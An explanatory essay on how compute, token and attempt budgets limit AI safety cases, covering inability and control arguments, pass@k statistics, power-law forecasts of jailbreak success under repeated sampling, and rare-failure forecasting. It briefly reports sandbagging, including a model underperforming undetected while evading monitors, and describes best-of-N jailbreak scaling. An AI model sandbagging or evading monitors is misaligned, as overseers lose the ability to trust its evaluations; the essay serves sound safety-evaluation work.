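# AI Safety Arguments That Assume Fixed Compute or Search Budgets

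## What a safety argument is and where a budget enters it

AI companies test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing them, and use the results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety argument is a chain of claims and evidence meant to show this. The tests run under a budget, which limits the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), attempts, hours or money the model may use on a task. A model that fails a task on one budget may succeed on a larger one, yet many published conclusions don't mention the budget.

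OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a small example. It reports how Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 on simulated cyberattacks. The firm ran each challenge several times and gave the model 50 turns per run, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded from the hard failures that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's account adds, without qualification, that the model does not automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. The 50-turn limit appears in the description of the test but not in the conclusion. The test shows only that the model did not solve the hard challenges within 50 turns, and cannot establish whether it would also have failed with 500.

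Elsewhere in the same document, a limit on the number of trials affected a result. An earlier OpenAI system, ChatGPT agent, had failed a simple network-intrusion exercise in all 16 of its original trials. When OpenAI ran 30 trials, the system succeeded once, and OpenAI attributed the change to the larger number of trials. One success in 30 is a low rate, but it changed the result from "did not solve" to "solved" with no change to the system.

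### Safety cases and their parts

A safety case is a safety argument written out for one system in one setting, so that someone other than its author can check it. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with a thousand deaths below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. Authors often draw a safety case as a tree. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which urges AI developers to borrow more from established safety engineering, includes a tree that runs from the top-level goal down to the supporting studies.

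Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. "The testers stopped the model too early" is a defeater for almost any claim that a model cannot do something. Reviewers can easily miss defeaters when they have only the developer's text, so *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators also read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous.

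In Buhl and colleagues' scheme, a budget would belong in the scope. The scope in their worked sketch allows for a year of progress in prompting and in scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns), and for further training with over a tenth of the original training compute. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new safety case. The sketch sets no margin for inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. Buhl and colleagues meant the sketch only as an illustration, and this gap was less serious in 2024 than it is now, because models then seldom performed much better when run for longer.

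### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they illustrate with someone who might steal a diamond. That person may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or not be a thief (trustworthiness), or the head of the security company may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI systems grow more powerful.

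An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. A red team, testers who play the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm. The team then devises proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. A budget enters the argument at this step because each test allows the system only some number of tokens and attempts.

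A control argument holds that restrictions and monitoring would prevent harm even if the system could cause it. Clymer and colleagues give control arguments the same structure as inability arguments, except that the red team has to get past the safeguards. So the relevant budget is how long and how often the red team tried.

A trustworthiness argument claims that the system would not do harm even if it could, because it has behaved well across a wide range of tests. Clymer and colleagues note that testers may put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) than all users combined put in after release. This is a budget problem, though they call it "distribution shift". Deference arguments rely on what an AI advisor says, when people have good reason to believe it. That reason is itself a trustworthiness argument about the advisor, so any limits on the advisor's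 tests also apply to the deference argument.

### Units of a budget

Tokens track inference compute more closely than other common units such as turns and hours, but a token count may cover output alone or include input as well. An agent usually sends its accumulated history back to the model at every turn, so total tokens grow much faster than output tokens. Limits stated in turns and hours can't be compared directly, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had to convert published limits to total tokens. A cap of 250 turns on one software benchmark came to about 16 million tokens, and a cap of 3.3 hours on another came to about 7.3 million.

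Wall-clock limits also penalise slowness. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models scored much higher with one scaffold than with another at the standard time limit on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Most of that gap closed when researchers extended the limit by up to 32 times. A finding that a model cannot do something in three hours may therefore no longer hold when the same model runs on faster hardware.

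Money is probably the unit closest to how an attacker would think. It also captures spending that token counts leave out, such as paid search services, which *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) includes in its cost per task. The study also replayed finished runs under a cap of 80 cents each to see which would still have succeeded. However, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out, larger budgets become affordable as token prices fall, so a safety argument tied to a fixed sum covers a shrinking share of the runs that sum can buy.

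An attempt is one independent run at a task, or one try at getting a forbidden output. Testers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Whatever the unit, a nominal budget matters only if the scaffold lets the model use it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run will exceed that limit. McFadyen and colleagues therefore had the model summarise its earlier turns whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. If a tester allows ten million tokens but the run ends when the text exceeds the model's limit, the tester has in effect tested a much smaller budget.

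### One long run or many short ones

A model can use ten million tokens serially, in one long run, or in parallel, in ten separate runs of a million each. A long run gives it room to explore and to correct its mistakes, while separate runs give it fresh starts. Which works better depends on the task.

McFadyen and colleagues measured this by holding the total fixed and changing only the split. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, one run of five million tokens solved 42% of the questions on average across models. Ten runs of half a million each solved 61%, counting a question as solved if any run got it. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, the ten-way split did better only when the total reached somewhere between five and ten million tokens, because shorter runs didn't get far enough to be useful. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, three recent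 models did worse with ten runs than with one, though the sample had only twelve problems, so the result is fragile. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a related pattern within a single budget, where extending the current session is the better use of tokens up to a certain point, after which it is better to start a new one.

The benefit of repeated attempts can also depend on whether the model is told that an answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly under two conditions. In one, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added about 9 percentage points without correctness feedback and about 25 with it. On three of the other four benchmarks, the researchers found no significant effect of feedback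 on eventual success.

Running attempts in parallel has a similar problem, since ten answers are of little use to someone who cannot tell which is right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten leading models, identifies this as the main limit on parallel attempts. The agents could produce a good answer and then fail to choose it.

A safety argument should rely on tests run under the conditions an attacker would face. A hacker can find out whether an exploit works by running it, while someone following a bad laboratory protocol may wait weeks for an unclear result. A test without feedback is therefore a fair model of the laboratory case, but it overstates safety in the hacking case.

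### The silent assumption

Let R(b) be the risk of some harm when whoever runs the system can spend up to b on it, with the split and the feedback held fixed. Let r be the highest acceptable risk and B the largest budget in the tests. The evidence, if it is good, supports this:

R(b) ≤ r for every budget b up to B.

The usual conclusion is simply that the risk is at most r. To get from one to the other, a reader has to supply a premise that nobody wrote down:

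R(b) ≤ r also for every budget above B that someone could realistically spend.

The arguments examined here assume that premise without stating it, and they fail if it is false. The budget bound, B, is the largest budget for which the argument is claimed to hold.

A test at B also covers smaller budgets, because anyone with a large budget can stop early. McFadyen and colleagues build this into their capability curves (plots of performance against budget) by crediting each run with its best result so far, so a curve never falls. This scoring is appropriate if the attacker can recognise success. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, and on a medical benchmark the models sometimes reached a correct answer and then abandoned it.

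The unstated assumption can be true in two ways. The capability curve may have flattened below the danger level, so that a larger budget adds little, or something may prevent anyone from using more than B. Neither follows from the model's failure at B, so each needs its own evidence. If the curve was still rising when the test stopped, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, AISI writes that caps on turns, tokens, time or spending "implicitly assume extra budget won't significantly change estimated performance". This assumption was reasonable for earlier models, which lost track of their work or got stuck, so more tokens mostly meant a larger bill. According to AISI, it began to fail for cyber tasks with the models of November 2025, which could productively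 use 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

More general criticism of AI testing had come close to the same point. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list and defend the assumptions behind their tests. For existing models they name three: that the testers thought of all the threats, that the proxy tasks are good stand-ins, and that elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) was adequate. A budget would come under elicitation, but they do not mention it separately. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that inferring a capability from a score presupposes a theory of what being capable means. "Can do it" might mean with any budget, or with a budget some attacker would commit, and testers ought to state which in their reports.

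A budget may be stated with a justification, stated without one, or left unstated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has examples of all three within a few pages. On a benchmark of real web vulnerabilities, OpenAI measured the success rate of single attempts and gave a reason that readers can dispute: an attack that works first time is cheaper and may slip past defences that look for mass attempts. For its simulated network attacks, OpenAI ran 16 trials per scenario, compared with 30 for GPT-5, and recorded a pass if any trial succeeded. It gave no reason alongside the number. Where OpenAI rules out its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", it describes the tests as using "high test-time-compute setups" but gives no figure. The budget may well have been very large, but a reader of the passage cannot check whether a determined attacker could exceed it.

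Keeping the clause in takes only a few words. AISI limited one estimate to Claude Sonnet 4.5 "with 2.5M tokens per task", and added that the cap understates what leading models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* presented this as a limitation "within the limits of our evaluation", gave the limit as 100 million tokens, and predicted better results with more tokens.

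### Changed weights and deliberate underperformance

Inability arguments also assume that the model's weights, the numbers set by training, will stay as they were in the test. Clymer and colleagues treat this as a separate premise, since someone who steals or downloads the weights can train the model further. Increasing the compute budget doesn't require access to the weights. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but runs with more parallel compute. OpenAI reports that on a test of obscure practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored slightly above it, at 81.67%.

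OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra compute could matter. Stating this assumption and its exceptions openly is much better than leaving them unstated. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post by outsiders, complains that the Pro version of GPT-5.4 was released without safety tests of its own, as far as its writers could find.

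The argument also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. A larger token budget doesn't prevent sandbagging, and a model that isn't sandbagging can still run out of tokens, so a developer has to rule out the two problems separately. A sandbagging model would fail at every budget, so its flat capability curve would look just like a real plateau.

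This matters most for inability arguments, because their standard definition is so strict. Clymer and colleagues require that the system be unable to cause the harm even on unmonitored servers with "access to substantial computation resources". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that holds "regardless of how it is modified or used". A test capped at 50 turns, or at a few million tokens, falls well short of either standard. Clymer and colleagues do ask developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task, but they meant that margin mainly to cover better scaffolds.

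A developer whose evidence covers only budgets up to B can raise B until it covers what a realistic attacker could use. Or the developer can claim only that the system cannot do the harm on any budget up to B. The evidence supports this weaker claim, but the claim rules out the harm only while attackers stay within B. If usage limits keep them there, the argument becomes partly a control argument and needs evidence that the limits work.

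## Low failure rates and repeated attempts

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it rarely misbehaves, for example giving a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, or never in 1,000. Such a figure estimates how likely the model is to fail on a single attempt. Whether that makes the model safe depends on how many attempts people will make after release.

### From one attempt to many

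Call it a failure when an attempt produces the forbidden output, and let p be the probability of a failure on one attempt. If attempts are independent and all have the same p, then k attempts in a row stay clean with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A person who wants the forbidden output succeeds when the model fails, so the chance of at least one failure in k attempts at a single request is the same quantity as pass@k. If the model fails with probability p = 0.001 on each attempt, that chance is 9.5% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

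The result is close to kp when kp is small, and it never exceeds kp. This ceiling holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as none has a failure probability above p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The product kp is also the average number of failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model will produce one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, since some days have several.

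A developer can also use the ceiling to set a target for p. Keeping p below r/k is enough to keep the chance of any failure over k attempts below the acceptable risk r. For a 1% risk, that means p below one in 100,000 over 1,000 attempts, or below one in 100 billion over a billion attempts. A claim that failures are rare needs a stated number of attempts, and r/p is a safe limit on that number.

### What a clean test allows

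Nobody observes p directly. Evaluators run n trials and count the failures, and for a well-trained model the count is often zero. Zero failures do not mean that p is zero. The usual way to express what remains possible is the 95% upper limit, the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For n = 1,000 this gives p = 0.003, or about 3/n, a shortcut that works for any large n.

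If p is 0.003, the next 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. This is because the limit is defined as the failure rate at which 1,000 trials have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. So at this confidence level, n trials without a failure cannot rule out a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next n attempts.

The 95% figure is a worst case within the limit. A forecast also requires a prior, which is how likely each value of p seemed before the test. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability of at least one failure in the next k attempts under that prior is k/(n + k + 1). When n and k are both 1,000, that is about 50%.

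| Further attempts after 1,000 clean trials | Chance of a failure if p is at the 95% upper limit | Chance of a failure under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 91% |

A developer could reasonably object that the uniform prior puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which are implausible for a model trained to refuse. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative with more weight near 0 and 1, lowers the estimated chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts from 50% to about 29%. The choice of prior matters this much because a test with no failures gives little information about how far below 0.003 the failure rate lies. Lowering the estimate to 1% takes either strong evidence from outside the test or a much larger test. If the developer uses the 95% upper limit as the failure rate, keeping the risk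 over k attempts to r takes roughly 3k/r clean trials, or 300,000 for a 1% risk over 1,000 attempts.

Small capability tests have the same weakness. ChatGPT agent failed its network exercise in all 16 attempts, which put the 95% upper limit on its success rate at 17%. If the true rate was one in 30, as the later trials suggest, all 16 attempts would fail 58% of the time, so the first result was weak evidence that the system couldn't do the exercise.

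The gap between testing and use is far wider for a public chatbot. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include no such failure, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that some outputs testers would almost never see will occur noticeably often in public use.

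Larger and more realistic tests help, but they can still miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, kept the opening of each, and had the new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in trials with GPT-5 models, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. But AlgeriaTech reports that it cannot reliably detect behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

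### When requests differ in difficulty

So far we have assumed that p is the same for every attempt. In practice, a model refuses some requests much more reliably than others, so the average failure rate across all requests can be very misleading.

Suppose 100 harmful requests have an average failure probability of 1% per attempt. If every request has p = 1%, about 63 of them will have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts on each, and practically all will have after 1,000. Now suppose instead that ten requests have p = 10% and the other ninety have p = 0. The average is still 1%, but only those ten can ever succeed, and each has a 65% chance of doing so within ten attempts. Applying the formula to the average would overestimate how many different requests eventually succeed and underestimate the danger from the ten weak ones. The average is of little use if the worst harm lies in one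 of those ten.

Angell and colleagues measured such differences by putting 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models and drawing 10,000 replies to each request. For comparison, they also generated a single reply to each request by always choosing the most likely next token. An automated judge scored every reply. Llama-3.1-8B's single reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 replies was harmful for 74.0% of them. The figures were 1.0% and 27.1% for Phi-4, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe on single replies. Llama-3.1-8B was slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after about 1,000 samples.

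The judge's mistakes also add up over 10,000 replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one reply flagged even if the model were perfectly safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. But the same judge flagged 17.9% of requests for Olmo and 74.0% for Llama, so its mistakes cannot explain most of Llama's figure unless its error rate varies a lot between models.

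Even for a single request, p depends on the wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful paraphrase. A test that repeats one wording 10,000 times may therefore miss harmful replies that a user could get by rephrasing the request.

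### Power laws from repeated sampling

In 2024 Brown and colleagues had language models try mathematics and coding problems many times over, in a study called *Large Language Monkeys*. They found a regular pattern, which Hughes and colleagues soon found for jailbreaks as well:

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Under this power law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by about the same factor.

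The power law is odd because the chance that a single problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts individually and found the exponential decline in each.

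Schaeffer and colleagues traced the power law to the mix of difficulties. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/k. If there are enough of these very hard problems, the unsolved share falls slowly. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). One model they examined, Llama 3 8B, departed from the power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the curve's decline.

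This complicates a safety argument, because what happens at 10,000 attempts depends on requests with p around one in 10,000. In a test with 100 attempts per request, nearly all of those requests would show no successes.

### The Beta-Bernoulli model

Those blank results still carry some information when analyzed together with the rest. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops such an analysis to predict the attack success rate at N, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts.

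1. Each request has its own fixed success probability θ, and every attempt on it is an independent draw with that probability (a Bernoulli trial).
2. Across requests, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A smaller α means that more requests have a θ very close to zero.
3. A request with probability θ remains unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N.
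4. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the exact unbroken share, U(N) = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)], where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.
5. For large N the second bracket approaches N^(−α), so U(N) ≈ C · N^(−α), with C standing for the first bracket.

The attack success rate at N is 1 − U(N). A larger α makes it climb faster. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but their formula leaves no doubt.)

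To fit α and β, they make n attempts on each request, count the successes, and choose the parameters under which those counts are most likely. A request with no success in 100 attempts goes in as exactly that, which is compatible with a small positive θ. Had they first converted the counts into rates, it would have gone in as a θ of zero. Their best-performing version then starts from the measured share at n and needs only α:

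U(N) ≈ U(n) · (n/N)^α.

Suppose α = 0.4 and 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, leaving 40% unbroken. Increasing the attempts to 10,000 multiplies the unbroken share by (1/100)^0.4, or about 0.16, which leaves 6% unbroken and gives a success rate of about 94%. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be 84%. Two simpler assumptions give very different results. If all requests were equally difficult, the success rate would already reach 99.99% at 1,000 attempts, whereas it would stay at 60% if requests still unbroken after 100 attempts could never be broken.

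The second of these assumptions, that a larger budget would change nothing, is close to the baseline that Feng and colleagues tried to improve on. The baseline treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate and applied the formula for repeated attempts. A request with one success in 100 attempts is then almost certain to succeed within 1,000, and a request with none never succeeds. The forecast share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share already broken within 100.

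Feng and colleagues compared both forecasts with measured results for 159 harmful requests, across three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. Their method's largest error came where the measured rate was 88.6%; it predicted 82.5%, and the baseline predicted 67.0%. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge, usually by two or three points or less. In a safety forecast, this is the worse direction for an error because it understates the risk. The measured rate also depended on the judge. For one pairing of attack method and model, it was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other.

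The ranking of methods also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts. A developer who compares methods at one attempt and then studies only the strongest may miss a method that is more successful over repeated attempts.

The law can also be used to estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests, and it took 484. For another attack they predicted 382, and it took 320. This is close to the kind of estimate a budget bound requires, but these predictions extrapolate only slightly beyond the attempts measured. Tests of the law's success-rate forecasts mostly stop at 1,000 attempts, ten times the measured budget, while the worked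 example above extrapolates to a hundred times the measured budget.

This analysis applies when someone keeps trying the same request. If many users each try a random request once, the distribution of difficulty doesn't affect the result, and the simple formula gives the right answer using the average probability. Feng and colleagues treat the two cases separately, and a developer has to decide which case the safety argument covers.

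### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

Members of the public mostly ask a chatbot many different queries, each once or a few times. The question then is how bad the worst of them will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this from a small sample using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

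Jones and colleagues give every query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Unlike a yes-or-no outcome, this probability is informative even when no reply in the test was bad. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. In a deployment of n queries, the highest elicitation probability should be near Q(n). They assume a Gumbel tail, under which −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. This lets them fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set, suitably transformed, and extend it to larger n.

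Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has one above 10^(−4). The test would almost certainly have shown no bad reply. But the exponent shrinks by a third for a tenfold increase in queries. If that pattern continues, one in 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability above about 10^(−2.67), and one in 100,000 will have one above about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

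For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as the evaluation set to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

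Jones and colleagues separately forecast how often queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability when few or none did so in the test. Average errors were about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. They also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one reply in a deployment is bad when the model answers each query once. This risk can be high even when no single query is likely to fail, because it accumulates across queries just as 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with k.

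Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that probability can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model. But real replies can be harmful in many wordings. In a smaller test with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled actual replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

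Jones and colleagues acknowledge three limits. A line fitted through ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the sample. Their forecasts spanned at most three orders of magnitude, and they expected longer forecasts to work but could not check. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real adversaries change their queries in response to the model.

### Later tests of the forecast

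Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others. An offensive first word is a mild harm and the models were fairly small, but the prompts were more natural than machine-written queries on a single theme.

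Their analysis explains why the two studies could disagree. Random noise in the top scores usually raises the forecast, while the shape of the tail can raise or lower it. If deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low. A better forecasting formula can't fix this if scores on common prompts are poor predictors of scores on rare ones. This was less of a problem for Jones and colleagues because they had generated all queries about a substance from one instruction.

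Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. On the WildChat prompts, this training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of actual risk, so a developer who did this would need to check the result with other tests.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random into two parts, estimated the probability of harm for the smaller part, and accurately predicted the worst cases in the larger part. This test was easier because the larger part was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and because, with 25 paraphrases of each request, almost every original request had versions in both.

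Angell and colleagues also reduce the need to extrapolate by sampling from an altered version of the model that fails often, then correcting for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The same number of samples from the original model would most likely have included no failures. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can rarely use it, and they applied it only to single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

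*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. The method divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If 10% of prompts reach the first level of severity, 10% of those reach the second, and 20% of those reach the level of interest, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The paper estimates the probability of extremely long replies this way with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

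### Dependence, unbreakable requests and the shape of the tail

The formulas for repeated attempts treat each attempt as independent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a Beta distribution in its forecasting method, states that this excludes any approach in which later attempts build on earlier ones. A user who learns from refusals will usually do better than the formula predicts. Dependence can also make repeated attempts less effective. If the model always picks its most likely next token, 1,000 identical requests yield the same reply and count as one attempt. A developer who closes an account after detecting a failure also prevents further attempts from that account. The kp ceiling still holds in all these cases, provided p is the highest failure probability that any attempt reaches, including attempts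 that build on earlier ones.

Some requests may have no chance of succeeding, for instance because a separate filter blocks every version of them. In the basic Beta model, the success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, so the rate levels off at 1 − π. In the worked example, 40% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts. If half of those are unbreakable and α stays at 0.4, success at 10,000 attempts is about 77% rather than 94%. A developer can't tell from 100 failed attempts whether a request's θ is zero or one in 100,000. To claim a plateau, the developer needs either far more attempts on the unbroken requests or an independent reason to expect one, such as how the filter works.

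Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in the common practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of success rates and extending it. The points on the line come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A more serious fault is that the curve can be the sum of two power laws, a large one that fades quickly and a small one that lasts. A test with few attempts mainly measures the first, so the fitted line predicts too much success at large k. Their forecasts improved when they fitted the distribution of difficulty, and also when they used more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the clean power law altogether because its exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

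A moderate error in the exponent α has little effect on the forecast success rate but a large effect on the estimated number of attempts needed to reach a given rate. If the success rate is again 60% at 100 attempts, the forecast for 10,000 attempts is 90% with α = 0.3 and 96% with α = 0.5. But the number of attempts needed to break 99% of the requests is about 22 million with α = 0.3 and 160,000 with α = 0.5. A budget bound that a developer calculates from such a fit can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, even when the forecast success rates look accurate.

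## Arguing that a model cannot do something

To argue that a model cannot cause some harm, a developer usually removes its refusals, gives it hard tasks and reports that it failed them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what else must be true for those failures to count as evidence of safety. Its template for cyberattacks starts from the claim that a hypothetical system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and splits that claim into narrower ones until test results can support them. Each split also needs a side-claim that the narrower claims fully cover the broader one.

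### The cyber template, premise by premise

Goemans and colleagues state the objective in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold. They say a real safety case should specify the deployment, for instance whether users reach the system through the developer's servers or download it. This affects who can limit spending, because a developer can cap or close an account on its own servers, but a downloaded system runs for as long as someone pays for the hardware.

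The risk models come next, and each combines an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little security knowledge, uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system would not raise this person to the level of an apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience.

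The template's definitions set explicit budgets for this step, giving both the non-expert and the apprentice up to $1,000 and several weeks per operation. A moderately resourced state has up to $10 million and several months, and a well-resourced one up to $1 billion and years. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens. Agents use far more input than output, and a run of 100 million tokens, 95% of them input, would cost $960. Even the poorest attackers in the template could just about afford the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed Mythos Preview.

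Developers need to test at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that require little skill, on the grounds that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. But in the template, the least skilled attackers also have the least money, and none of the listed attackers has both little skill and $1 million to spend. A system that fails with a budget of $1,000 might succeed with $1 million.

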